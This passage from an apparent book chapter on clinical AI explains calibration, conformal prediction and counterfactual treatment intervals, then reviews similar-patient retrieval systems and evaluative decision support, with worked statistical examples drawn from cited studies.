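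In *Precision Radiotherapy via Information Integration of Expert Human Knowledge and AI Recommendation*, Sun, Niraula and colleagues (2022) applied both techniques to a treatment decision. They used data from 67 lung cancer patients who had radiotherapy in three stages, with physicians able to adjust the dose in the last. A Bayesian network selected the 12 of 250 variables most closely related to tumour control and lung inflammation. A neural network, corrected by Gaussian processes, then predicted how these variables would respond to a dose. Further Gaussian processes converted these predictions into probabilities of both outcomes, each with a range.

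The ranges were often wider for the AI's dose than for the physician's, as they should be, since the physician's dose is the one the patient received. For one patient, the AI proposed a higher dose that seemed likely to control the tumour better with similar lung risk, and the system recommended following it. For another, the range around the AI's dose was so wide that Sun and colleagues recommended keeping to the physician's.

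The system rated the AI's dose better for 35 of the 67 patients. That count deserves some scepticism, because the system simulates many possible results for each dose and uses a t-test to check whether the averages differ. With enough simulated results, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The patients had also already finished treatment, so nobody found out whether the AI's doses would have worked better for those 35.

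### Whether the stated confidence is right

Developers can test calibration by grouping patients with similar forecasts. Among patients with a forecast risk of 40%, about 40% should have the event. AUC, the measure that most papers put first, doesn't test calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Halving every forecast risk would leave the AUC unchanged.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, where a decision may depend on whether the chance of a good recovery is very low or merely low. Treatment decisions made it impossible to observe whether some of these patients could have recovered, so the researchers asked experts to judge these unclear cases. Models with similar AUCs on the clear cases gave very different recovery probabilities for the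 unclear ones, and the paper identifies miscalibration as the main failure. Models that agreed better with the experts on unclear cases were generally less accurate on the clear ones, so a hospital that picks a model by AUC makes this trade-off without noticing.

Forecasts of how a patient's condition will develop have a similar weakness. *PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN* (2026) predicts a range of possible futures for vital signs such as blood pressure, and calls the quality of its uncertainty estimates "useful but imperfect". A risk score computed from those futures was less well calibrated than scores from dedicated classifiers. A model can describe ordinary fluctuations well but miss the rare patterns that come before a catastrophe.

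### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can get a properly calibrated range out of almost any model, even a bad one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the method, whose simplest form is split conformal prediction.

Suppose a model forecasts blood pressure four hours ahead, and its developers kept 19 patients out of the training data. They run the model on these calibration patients, compare each forecast with the actual reading, and rank the 19 absolute errors from smallest to largest. If a new patient comes from the same population, her error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest of the 19 errors is 18 in 20, or 90%. If that 18th error is 9 mmHg and her forecast is 68 mmHg, her 90% prediction interval is 59 to 77 mmHg.

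For n calibration patients and a target of 1 − α, the developers take the k-th smallest error, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 patients and a 90% target, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18. With only eight patients, k would be 9, and there is no ninth error to use, so no finite interval has the guarantee.

The argument holds even if the model is inaccurate, because a model that makes large errors on the calibration patients gets wide intervals. However, the new patient must be like the calibration patients, which may stop being true if the hospital changes its fluid protocol or starts admitting sicker people.

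The 90% is also an average over patients. Imagine that 80 of every 100 patients are stable and 20 are not, and that the ±9 interval contains the actual reading for 78 of the stable patients but only 12 of the unstable ones. The interval is then right for 90% of patients overall, but for only 60% of unstable patients like Ruth Silva. Developers can't fix this completely. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) reports a proof that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual history without assumptions about how continuous data are distributed.

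Developers can reduce the problem by calibrating separately within groups, such as patients already on a vasopressor, if each group has enough patients. They can also let the model predict a wider range for patients who are harder to forecast, then correct that range. The guarantee also holds only on average across possible sets of calibration patients. With 19 patients per set, about one set in twelve would give an interval that covers fewer than 80% of future patients.

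*Uncertainty Quantification-Incorporated Ensemble Model for Personalized Prediction of Severe Radiotherapy-Induced Immunosuppression* (2026) combines conformal prediction with an ensemble to forecast how far radiotherapy for oesophageal cancer will lower a patient's count of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. The paper describes its prediction intervals as personalised and mathematically guaranteed. Both descriptions are fair, but a reader could easily take them together to mean that the guarantee holds for each patient, which conformal prediction does not provide.

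### Intervals for each treatment option

A doctor comparing treatments needs an interval for how this patient would do on each one. But each treatment's interval is calibrated on patients who received that treatment, and doctors didn't choose those patients at random.

In the 200-patient example, 80 of the 100 treated patients were severely ill. Suppose a model's blood pressure forecasts under treatment were within 9 mmHg of the actual value for 95% of the severe patients but only 70% of the mild ones, because the training data had few treated mild cases. Among the treated patients, the ±9 mmHg interval covers 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. But half of all 200 patients are mild cases, so if everyone got the drug, the same interval would cover 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%.

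Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, correct this by weighting each calibration patient by one over the probability of receiving the treatment, as recurrent marginal structural networks do. Mild patients, whose errors are larger, then count in proportion to their share of all patients, and the interval widens until it covers the outcome for 90% of all patients.

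This usefully exposes a lack of support in the records. If, according to the method, patients like this one never receive the treatment, the weight is infinite and so is the interval. An interval with no limits does not help clinicians at the bedside, but it accurately reflects what the records contain and is much safer than a confident extrapolation.

In a randomised trial the researchers know each patient's probability of treatment, so the guarantee holds exactly. With hospital records they have to estimate it. Lei and Candès prove that, given enough data, coverage will still be about right if either the treatment probabilities or the predicted ranges of outcomes are accurate. They compared their method with three established ones on simulated patients, aiming for 95% coverage of individual effects. Theirs came close in every setting, while the others often fell well short. This was predictable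 for two of the three, because their intervals describe the *average* effect among similar patients and leave out aleatoric uncertainty. A doctor who reads such an interval as a range for one patient will be far too confident.

These confidence estimates are unreliable when there is unmeasured confounding. If doctors had unrecorded reasons to withhold the drug from the sickest patients, the interval for the outcome under treatment will be too optimistic. Checking it against later readings won't reveal the error, because the same selection affects those readings.

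### Why two intervals don't make a comparison

Suppose the display shows a blood pressure of 59 to 77 on vasopressor and 55 to 73 on fluid. The choice between them may still matter, even though the intervals overlap heavily.

The same hidden factors, such as how far the infection has relaxed her blood vessels, might determine the response to both treatments. Every patient might then end up exactly 4 mmHg higher on vasopressor than on fluid, making vasopressor the better choice for raising anyone's pressure. Or patients who respond well to one treatment may respond badly to the other. One patient might then reach 77 on vasopressor but only 55 on fluid, a difference of 22, while another would reach 59 on vasopressor and 73 on fluid, a difference of −14. Both situations produce the same pair of intervals, and we can't tell from the records which is real, because each patient's pressure is recorded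 after only one of the two treatments.

Subtracting opposite ends of the two intervals gives a cautious range for the difference, from −14 to 22. Two 90% intervals guarantee only 80% coverage for the difference, so a 90% guarantee requires two 95% intervals.

Lei and Candès got narrower ranges by starting with past patients, for whom one of the two outcomes is known. If a past patient reached 70 on vasopressor and her range for fluid is 55 to 73, the difference for her lies between −3 and 15. A second model then learns to predict such ranges for new patients. In simulations, a quick version of this method gave much narrower ranges than subtraction and still covered about 95% of the true differences, though without a formal guarantee. On a dataset modelled on a large trial of a behavioural intervention, no one's range was entirely above zero until the researchers lowered the confidence level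 below 75%. Even with good methods, clear evidence that one option is better for a particular person may be rare.

Overlapping intervals are also misleading for average risks, but in a different way. If the estimated risk of death is 30% ± 5 points on one treatment and 38% ± 5 points on another, the intervals overlap. But two independent errors seldom both reach their limits in opposite directions. The margin for the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so the 8-point difference is distinguishable from zero.

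*Admissible Diffusion for Multimodal Interventional Trajectories* (2026) used records of 1,687 intensive care stays to forecast lactate, urine output and a kidney value under no treatment and under sustained vasopressor and fluid. It compared the gap between the two forecasts with the model's typical error on the treatments that patients actually received. According to the paper, this comparison cannot rank the plans or show that the treatments have little effect, because the records don't show what would have happened to the same patients under a different plan.

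### Choosing a treatment when forecasts are uncertain

A system could also take the uncertainty into account before it recommends anything. Schwarz, Casolo and Kilbertus (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Treatment Selection for Clinical Time Series*, score each plan by its distance from a desired outcome plus a penalty for uncertainty:

score = (forecast − target)² + λ × variance

The system picks the plan with the lowest score, and λ sets how much certainty counts. Suppose the target blood pressure is 65. Plan A has a forecast of 66 with a standard deviation of 8, and plan B has a forecast of 62 with a standard deviation of 2. With λ at 0, A scores 1 and B scores 9, so the system picks A. With λ at 1, A scores 65 and B scores 13, so it picks B. If λ is very large, the system will pick a plan that leads almost certainly to a pressure of 50, because certainty then counts for more than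 closeness to the target.

Schwarz and colleagues tested five forecasting methods on two groups of simulated patients, one with COVID-19 and one receiving fluid for low blood pressure. A heavier penalty usually brought the results closer to the target, but in the fluid simulation, increasing it beyond a certain size made some methods' results worse. They mostly estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout because it is fast, though they noted that earlier work had found it a poor approximation.

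λ sets how much a risky chance of a better result is worth compared with a safe, mediocre one, so it builds a value judgement into the advice, as the AI Clinician's rewards do.

### Finding out what would reduce the uncertainty

A wide interval alone gives a doctor little to act on. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) try to trace the uncertainty to particular inputs. Their network compresses a patient's record into a short summary, and a second network reconstructs the record from that summary. A large reconstruction error suggests that the patient is unlike those in the training data. The method weights each input's reconstruction error by how much that input influenced the prediction, then adds up the results.

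In one case the model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man. The total uncertainty was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist commented that yes or no was insufficient and that doctors must know how much he smokes. A clinician could ask about this, though the idea came from the oncologist. The score shows only that the network rebuilt this entry badly, not that a fuller smoking history would have corrected the prediction. Seeing a score also doesn't ensure caution. Five experts who saw such scores for blood-cell images still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses.

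SepsisLab links more directly to action by suggesting laboratory tests. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, began by interviewing five physicians and a nurse about the sepsis alert in their hospital's records system. The clinicians found that the alert came late, was inaccurate and gave no guidance on what to do next. One emergency physician said that following it would put the team three to four hours behind.

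SepsisLab plots the patient's sepsis risk to date as a line and projects it four hours ahead, with a shaded band for uncertainty. A list beside the chart ranks up to five missing tests. When a clinician selects one, a second line and band show how the projection would be expected to change if the result were available.

To compute the band, the program repeatedly draws plausible values for all the missing measurements and runs the model. The spread of the resulting risks is the uncertainty. To rank a test, the program draws 500 possible results for it and averages the spread that remains after each. The test with the largest expected reduction in spread goes to the top of the list. In intensive care records with all laboratory results hidden, the model had an AUC of 0.79. The AUC rose to 0.89 when the program could request the 9.6% of results it ranked most useful, compared with 0.90 with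 every result.

A band calculated this way covers only the uncertainty from missing measurements. It would shrink to nothing once every test is back, even though a model with an AUC of 0.90 still makes mistakes. A clinician could easily take the narrow band to mean that the risk estimate itself is now reliable.

The same six clinicians then tried a prototype on records of ten patients, in sessions of about half an hour. All of them liked the projection and the test suggestions. One said of the suggested tests, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs." Some worried about whether such a complex model would be reliable, and one warned against showing too much information at once. Two wanted the chart to also show how particular treatments might change the patient's course, which SepsisLab doesn't do. These are first impressions from people who had helped to shape the design, and the study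 didn't measure whether their diagnoses improved.

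## Showing similar past patients

An outcome forecast summarizes the outcomes of many past patients in one figure, such as a 40% risk of death. Case retrieval shows the clinician some of those patients' cases instead. For Ruth Silva, a system would search the records for patients in a similar condition, then list how their doctors treated them and what happened to them.

### The case for precedents

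Clinicians already use past cases to reason about new ones. *Mind the gap* (Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues, 2026), a review of image search in radiology, describes how radiologists who are unsure about a scan look for earlier cases in textbooks and online, or ask a colleague. Clinicians remember recent and dramatic cases most easily, whereas a computer can search every record in the hospital.

Seeing the individual cases also lets doctors exclude patients who aren't relevant, which they can't do with a single figure such as 40%. Suppose one of the past patients similar to Ruth Silva had terminal cancer and died after the patient's family asked the doctors to stop treatment. Ruth's doctor can see that this death has no bearing on vasopressors and disregard it. If a search finds only three similar patients, the doctor can also see how little evidence there is.

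Past cases matter most for patients whom no trial has covered. Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland (2011), in *Evidence-Based Medicine in the EMR Era*, describe a 13-year-old girl with lupus whom they treated at Stanford. Her kidneys were leaking protein and her pancreas was inflamed, which put her at risk of a blood clot. Anticoagulants prevent clots but can cause bleeding, and doctors don't usually give them to children with lupus. The team found no relevant studies, and their colleagues disagreed about what to do. So one doctor searched the records of 98 children with lupus, which took less than four hours. Ten had developed clots, including 5 of the 8 with an inflamed pancreas and 7 of the 23 with lasting, heavy protein loss. The team gave the girl anticoagulants within a day of admission, and she had no clot and no harm from the drug.

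This case strongly supports the use of precedents, but Frankovich and colleagues concede that they may never know whether they decided correctly. Their estimate that an inflamed pancreas made a clot about 12 times as likely is based on eight children, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.8 to 27 times. The search also didn't compare clot rates in children who got anticoagulants with rates in those who didn't, so the doctors had to judge the drugs' benefit from other knowledge.

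### From a heart databank to hospital software

In the 1970s, doctors at Duke University in North Carolina were already using a computer to look up similar past patients. *A new information system for medical practice* (Rosati, McNeer and colleagues, 1975) describes their databank of more than 3,000 patients with suspected or confirmed coronary artery disease. The Duke team collected follow-up information after six months, after a year and then annually, so a doctor with a new patient could see what had happened to similar ones. By 1996 the databank held 70,000 patients. That year its director used it to answer a question from the Washington Post about whether Boris Yeltsin was healthy enough to run for re-election, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Database improves health care* (1996).

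The Duke team also found that such a search can easily mislead. For *Clinical Judgment and Statistics* (1980), Lee, McNeer and colleagues took 1,073 databank patients who had all had medical treatment rather than surgery, split them at random into two groups, and pretended that each group had received a different treatment. Overall survival was similar, as expected. But among the 298 patients with three diseased arteries, an abnormally contracting heart and no history of heart failure, 60% of one group and 80% of the other were alive after three years. Adjusting for other risk factors did not remove the difference. A doctor looking up "patients like mine" would have wrongly concluded that one treatment was much better.

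Accidents like this are common when there are many comparisons. If two treatments are equally good and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in *k* independent comparisons is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

That is 40% for 10 comparisons and 64% for 20. If a hospital's doctors search for similar patients every day, they will soon have made far more than 20 comparisons.

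After the lupus case, *A 'green button' for using aggregate patient data* (Longhurst, Harrington and Shah, 2014) proposed a button in the electronic record that would let any clinician draw on the records of past patients. It also proposed using the button to identify the questions that most needed a randomised trial.

Stanford then built a service in which specialists answered doctors' questions using the records of similar past patients. Gombar, Callahan and colleagues (2019) argued in *It is time to learn from patients like mine* that hospital records are too incomplete, and the statistical methods too limited, for a self-service tool that gives results straight to a physician. A doctor emailed a question, and a physician trained in informatics helped make it precise by defining the group of patients, the treatment, an alternative, the outcome and the period. A data specialist identified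 the patients, a data scientist analysed their records, and the team explained the report in person.

*Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service* (Callahan, Gombar and colleagues, 2021) reports on the service's first 100 requests. The team completed 83, and some of the others failed because too few patients met the criteria. The requesting doctors said that ten consultations changed patient care. None of those ten came from the 29 requests about the outcomes of approved drugs or the four requests to compare treatments in understudied groups. The median wait was five days, which is acceptable for a decision about long-term medication but would be too long to help Ruth Silva.

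The Stanford team tested its treatment comparisons on drugs and outcomes that earlier projects had listed as unrelated. The team still found a significant link for 27 of 137 pairs (20%) from one list and 7 of 42 (17%) from another. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so most of these false positives probably came from differences between the patients that matching had not removed. When the team repeated its real consultations on two insurance databases, 68% and 74% of the results agreed with the originals. Callahan and colleagues point out that randomised trials agree with each other only 67% to 87% of the time.

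Commercial versions now exist. Atropos Health licenses the Stanford technology and sells the service to other hospitals, according to Medical Xpress' *Data-powered consult service shown to help doctors diagnose illness, guide treatments* (2021). Epic, a large American supplier of electronic records, offers a feature called Best Care Choices, which shows a doctor how similar patients responded to the treatments under consideration. It draws on Epic's Cosmos database, which holds over 300 million patient records, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Advocate Health Adopts Epic Cosmos* (2026). In an example from Healthcare Innovation's *Epic to Pilot Decision Support Tools Using Real-World Data*, a doctor choosing a drug for a man with newly diagnosed high blood pressure would see how much past treatments had lowered blood pressure in similar patients.

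This is much closer to the self-service tool that Gombar's team warned against. A database of that size helps with the problem of small samples, but it doesn't show why doctors chose one drug over another. Epic is describing its own product, and the figures on the Stanford service come from the people who built it. Callahan and colleagues themselves call for studies at several hospitals to measure whether patients do better.

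### How the search works

A search program describes each patient by a list of numbers, calculates the distance between the new patient and every past one, picks the nearest, and summarises what happened to them. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Patient similarity analytics for explainable clinical risk prediction*, did this for people with diabetes, high blood pressure or abnormal blood fats at a clinic in Singapore. They described each patient by 69 variables, including age, laboratory values and drug doses, and rescaled each variable to run from 0 to 1. Three clinicians then agreed on weights for the variables. The distance between patients A and B is

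d(A, B) = √ Σ [wᵢ × (aᵢ − bᵢ)]²

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two patients' rescaled values for variable *i*, wᵢ is its weight, and the sum runs over all the variables.

The clinicians gave age a weight of 5 and the number of years with each disease a weight of 10, but how much each feature counts also depends on the rescaling. The records reached back about five years, so the disease durations span about five years. If ages span 80 years, a 16-year difference in age adds 5 × 16/80 = 1 before squaring, and so does a six-month difference in how long two patients have had diabetes, since 10 × 0.5/5 = 1. A user who sees only the weights would be unlikely to guess that these two differences count equally.

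The program finds the ten most similar past patients and lists them with coloured markers for the next five years. Green means no complications, orange means some complications or a worsening test result, and red means several complications. If four of the ten had a complication, the program gives the new patient a risk of 40%. The doctor can also open any of the ten records as a timeline.

In a mock consultation, a doctor saw a 40-year-old man with poorly controlled diabetes, and four of his ten neighbours had an orange or red marker. The doctor opened the record of a 59-year-old who had started insulin, brought their blood sugar under control and avoided all complications. Fang and colleagues suggest using a case like this to persuade the patient to start insulin, or using a neighbour who did badly to alarm him.

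A true story may well motivate someone, but it is very weak evidence for insulin because the doctor chose it for its ending. To learn anything about insulin from these ten people, the doctor would need to know how many took it and how they fared compared with those who didn't. Doctors should also look at the individual cases. Reading the record lets a clinician notice the 19-year age gap and perhaps reasonably reject this past patient as too old.

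The ten-neighbour retrieval method was less accurate here than the two best conventional models, with an AUC of 0.718 compared with about 0.765. Without the clinicians' weights, its AUC fell to 0.688. Fang and colleagues propose that such a tool may need less scrutiny before use than other models, since it describes what happened to similar people and doesn't predict what will happen to this patient. That seems wrong to the extent that anyone acts on the description, because a patient who hears that four in ten people like him had complications will take that as his own risk. Developers can check the calibration of that figure as they would for any other forecast.

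### Twelve patients out of a hundred

Ten similar past patients are too few to compare treatments, and even 100 may not be enough. Suppose a doctor is considering diuretics, drugs that make the kidneys remove fluid, for an intensive care patient whose lungs have begun to fill. The system finds the 100 most similar past patients.

| Neighbours | Patients | Died | 95% confidence interval for the risk |
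|---|---|---|---|
| Received diuretics | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5% to 57% |
| Did not | 88 | 30 (34%) | 24% to 45% |

Diuretics seem to lower the risk of death by 9 percentage points, but one more death among the 12 patients who received them would have raised that group's death rate to 33% (4 of 12) and nearly eliminated the difference.

The interval in the first row comes from asking which true risks could plausibly have produced 3 deaths in 12. If the true risk is *p*, the probability of exactly *j* deaths among 12 patients is

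P(j) = C(12, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ʲ

where C(12, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* patients from 12. With a true risk of 5.5%, the chance of seeing three or more deaths is only 2.5%. With a true risk of 57%, the chance of seeing three or fewer is also 2.5%. Any risk between these limits fits the records reasonably well, so diuretics might save most such patients or kill more than half of them.

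The doctor could ask for more neighbours. Estimating a risk of 25% to within 5 percentage points either way takes about 290 treated patients. If 12 in every 100 neighbours received diuretics, the doctor would need about 2,400 neighbours. That is one in seven of all the admissions in the Boston data behind the AI Clinician, and many of them would no longer resemble the patient much. Adding neighbours therefore makes the estimate more precise but the group less similar to the patient. A bigger database reduces this trade-off, but no choice of group size avoids it.

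Timing can also distort the table. Suppose 8 of the 30 deaths without diuretics came in the first few hours, before doctors would have started the drug in anyone. Those patients count against "no diuretics" only because they died too early to get them. Leaving them out gives 22 deaths among 80 patients, or 27.5%, compared with 25% with diuretics. As in the 200-patient example, the doctors also had reasons for their choices. Diuretics can lower blood pressure, so doctors may have reserved them for patients with stronger circulation.

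### Choosing what counts as similar

All these counts depend on the distance measure, and one that looks sensible can contradict medical judgement. *Using Domain Knowledge and Data-Driven Insights for Patient Similarity Analytics* (Oei, Fang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 150. By subtraction, patients at 125 and 175 are equally far from this patient, but a doctor would group the patient with the one at 175, because both have high blood pressure and the one at 125 doesn't. Oei and colleagues therefore sorted the measurements into ranges from clinical guidelines, and learned the weights from pairs of patients that two physicians had labelled as similar or dissimilar.

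Clinicians can read hand-chosen features like these and object to them, but the features leave out whatever nobody thought to include or record. Fang's team, for example, had no data on diet and left out sex because they considered its link to complications weak.

A neural network can instead learn an embedding from the records or images themselves. This matters most for images, where older systems searched by hand-made measures of texture, brightness or shape. Spada and colleagues describe the resulting "semantic gap" between a radiologist, who looks for a tumour with spiky edges, and the computer, which compares patterns of pixels. Learned embeddings come closer to what clinicians look for, but it is hard to tell what each number in them stands for.

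Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features*, searched magnified photographs of skin lesions in this way. They trained a network to name the diagnosis, then took the 2,048 numbers that it computes just before its final step as the embedding of each image. For two embeddings *u* and *v*, the program calculates the cosine similarity,

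(u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

which is 1 if the two lists of numbers are proportional to each other and lower the more their patterns differ. It then retrieves the images with the highest values. If four of the five nearest images show melanoma, it counts the probability of melanoma as 80%.

An embedding trained for one purpose may work poorly for another. One trained to predict death may place a patient with liver failure next to a patient with a brain haemorrhage because both have the same high risk, but neither case would help a doctor decide how much fluid to give the other patient. Similarly, Spada and colleagues note that the shape of a lesion on a scan matters for diagnosis, while its change in volume matters for judging whether a treatment works. Most image searches also compare single examinations, so they would match a shrinking tumour with a growing one of the same size. Spada and colleagues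 propose searching for whole sequences of scans instead.

Another remedy is to let users correct the search. SMILY, a 2019 search tool for pathology images, let users refine what counts as similar. A pathologist may want tissue with similarly shaped glands when the search has returned tissue with a similar stain, and only the pathologist knows which matters for the case. According to Spada and colleagues, no radiology system yet lets clinicians choose the kind of similarity when they search. There is no commercial product for similarity search in radiology. SMILY showed that searching by similarity is feasible in pathology, but no such tool is in widespread diagnostic use there.

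A prototype network learns a small set of typical examples during training, perhaps ten for each diagnosis, instead of searching the whole archive for each new patient. It scores how closely a new case resembles each prototype and calculates its output from those scores. In some designs every prototype is a real training case, or part of one, while in others it is a point in the embedding that matches no actual patient. A clinician can study a few dozen prototypes in advance, but not an archive of thousands. However, training selects prototypes for their use in prediction, so they aren't a representative sample of patients, and the share of them who died can't be used to estimate a new patient's risk.

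### Explanation or independent evidence

Retrieved cases can show how a model reached its output or provide evidence about whether that output is right. The same list of patients could do either, and which one it does affects how much weight to give to agreement between the cases and the output.

In Fang's program, the cases explain the output completely, because the 40% is just four patients out of ten. The AI Clinician could similarly show the records of the other patients in Ruth Silva's state. Her doctor could learn a lot from them about how the system reached its advice, but could not use them to confirm the advice, because it is already based on them.

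The skin-image network makes its diagnosis without consulting the images that the search retrieves, so those images don't show how it reached the diagnosis. They also aren't an independent check, because the search uses the network's own embedding. If the network has failed to learn some warning sign, the classifier and the search will both miss it. Consistent with this, Tschandl and colleagues found similar AUCs for skin cancer with the two methods. In three collections, the AUCs were 0.842, 0.806 and 0.852 with 16 retrieved images, and 0.830, 0.810 and 0.847 with the network's ordinary output. When a doctor sees "melanoma" above 14 similar melanomas, the images therefore add little evidence beyond the diagnosis itself.

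The archive can still add information that the network lacks, because its images may be labeled with diagnoses the network was not trained to recognize. Tschandl and colleagues tested networks trained on three diagnoses on a collection with eight. Retrieval scored about twice as high as the networks' own output on a measure of precision averaged over the diagnoses (0.368 against 0.184 for one network).

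If similar patients are to serve as evidence, a system should find them with a different measure of similarity from the model's, and preferably in other records. The Stanford consultations come closer to this, since a clinician defined the group and no recommendation model was involved. DITTO's curves from similar patients were valuable for the related reason that they could, and did, differ from its simulation.

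Oei and colleagues tested whether doctors accept the cases as similar. For each of 80 patients, they mixed the ten nearest neighbours with ten patients picked at random, and asked two physicians to choose the ten most similar. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The physicians' choices agreed with the program's at 0.72 and 0.86, and with each other's at only 0.66. Since each physician chose ten of the twenty patients, a kappa of 0.66 means that the two classified about 83% of the patients alike.

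Telling neighbours from random patients is easy, so agreement would probably be lower if the alternatives were, say, the next ten neighbours. Still, the program's choices matched each physician's more closely than the physicians' choices matched each other. Clinicians have no single notion of similarity that a computer could reproduce. A distance is most likely to suit a clinician when it uses the measurements and thresholds that clinicians use, compares patients with the same diseases, and addresses one defined question.

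Patients can also be useful for comparing treatments without looking similar to a clinician. One of the Stanford team's methods matched patients on their estimated probability of receiving the treatment. A young patient with severe disease and an old one with mild disease may both have had a 30% chance of getting a drug. A doctor wouldn't consider them similar, but groups matched this way can be fairly compared if the estimates account for everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. A display of these matches loses the main attraction of precedents, because the doctor can no longer judge a case by whether it resembles the patient.

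### Retrieving groups instead of patients

CURE gives up individual cases altogether. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Understanding via Retrieval-aware Multimodal Modeling for Time-to-Event Survival Prediction*, argue that searching for similar cancer patients directly is unreliable, because their records contain tens of thousands of genetic measurements, many of them noisy or missing. CURE instead learns a few hidden groups of patients and estimates how strongly a new patient belongs to each. Some groups differ in how long patients survive without the treatment, others in how they respond to it. The forecast is a weighted average over every combination of a survival group *k* and a response group *m*:

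S(t | x, a) = Σ P(k, m | x) × Sₖₘ(t)^exp(hₖ + a × ωₘ)

S(t | x, a) is the chance that a patient with record *x* survives beyond time *t*, where *a* is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it. P is the patient's degree of membership, and Sₖₘ is a basic survival curve for the combination. The term hₖ adjusts that curve to the patient's own risk, and ωₘ is the effect of treatment in response group *m*.

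Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of surviving five years untreated. In one response group, the treatment halves the death rate at every moment (exp(ω) = 0.5), which raises survival to 0.7^0.5, or about 84%. In the other group, the treatment has no effect. If this patient belongs 80% to the first group and 20% to the second, the survival forecast is about 81% with treatment (0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 70%) and 70% without it.

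Nguyen and colleagues tested CURE on 1,980 patients with breast cancer and 505 with lung cancer, measuring how often it correctly ranked two patients' survival. It scored 0.752 for lung cancer, well above the next best model's 0.616. For breast cancer it scored 0.669, almost the same as the next best model's 0.668. These scores cover only the treatments patients received, and the researchers state that CURE's forecasts for the treatment a patient did not receive assume no unmeasured confounding.

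In the breast cancer data, CURE found three response groups. Treatment lowered the predicted risk by about 0.6 percentage points in the group that benefited least and 2.8 points in the group that benefited most, where the benefit had a standard deviation of 2 points. Nguyen and colleagues call the groups interpretable, and the groups may help researchers study which patients respond. But a doctor who doubts that her patient belongs 80% to the first group has no past patients to examine or exclude.

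## Objections to attaching explanations to recommendations

A system that shows forecasts and similar cases to Ruth Silva's doctor would normally put them next to a recommended dose, as reasons to accept it. Critics disagree about what is wrong with this. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, would keep the evidence and drop the recommendation. Other researchers would keep the recommendation, drop the explanations of single outputs, and ask clinicians to rely on rigorous testing of the system. Fok and Weld think an explanation is useful only if it helps the user check the answer.

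### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller imagines two friends who help with hard decisions. Bluster always gives an answer and then defends it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. In a survey during a talk, only three people out of more than 100 preferred Bluster.

Most AI advice consists of a recommendation and the reasons for it. A doctor who disagrees can find out why the system recommended its option, but learns little about the strengths of her own plan. In Miller's alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, the clinician chooses which options to examine. The system then gives evidence for and against each one, even options it rates as unlikely to be right.

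Miller bases this on research showing that experts tend to pick a few likely options by intuition and then test them. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. A conventional recommendation supplies the early idea but usually no evidence against it.

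For diagnosis, a system can score each piece of evidence with a quantity called the weight of evidence:

WoE(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Here *h* is a possible diagnosis and *x* is a finding. Suppose that 60% of lesions of one skin cancer bleed, compared with 20% of other lesions. The ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm is about 1.1, so bleeding supports that diagnosis. If 10% of these cancers have changed colour recently, compared with 30% of other lesions, a colour change scores about −1.1 and cancels out the bleeding. Adding the scores assumes that the findings are independent. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a web tool that presents positive and negative evidence of this kind for each possible diagnosis of a skin image.

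The formula needs a hypothesis that is either true or false, such as "this lesion is a melanoma", and a treatment recommendation like "more vasopressor" isn't one. The evidence for or against a treatment is mostly what it would lead to, so outcome forecasts would have to replace the weights used in diagnosis. This fits Miller's criteria for good decision support, which include helping people identify each option's possible outcomes and judge which are most likely. He also lists similar past cases as a form of evidence.

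If Ruth Silva's doctor proposed more fluid, the system would forecast her blood pressure and her risk of fluid in the lungs, show how uncertain both forecasts are, and retrieve cases of similar patients who did well or badly after fluid. The doctor could then ask for the same information about vasopressors. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues have since studied related sepsis displays, which they call reasoning cues.

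But forecasts can imply a recommendation even when the system doesn't state one. If the screen gives a 60% chance of survival on a vasopressor and 52% on fluid, everyone can see which treatment the system would recommend. Leaving out the recommendation makes a difference only when the outcomes conflict, for instance if one treatment offers better survival and the other a better chance of going home without kidney damage. The doctor then has to weigh the outcomes, and Miller concedes that evaluative AI doesn't help people work out how much each one matters to those affected.

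Miller also limits his proposal, evaluative AI, to infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where the decision-maker has time to explore. Sepsis treatment is high-stakes, but doctors adjust it every few hours or more often. Miller expects evaluative AI to take more mental effort than a recommendation, and says users may like it less.

### Experiments with evaluative AI

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 lay people to estimate how likely each of 12 houses was to have a low, medium or high price. One group saw an AI prediction with the evidence for it. A second group saw only that evidence. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, again without a prediction.

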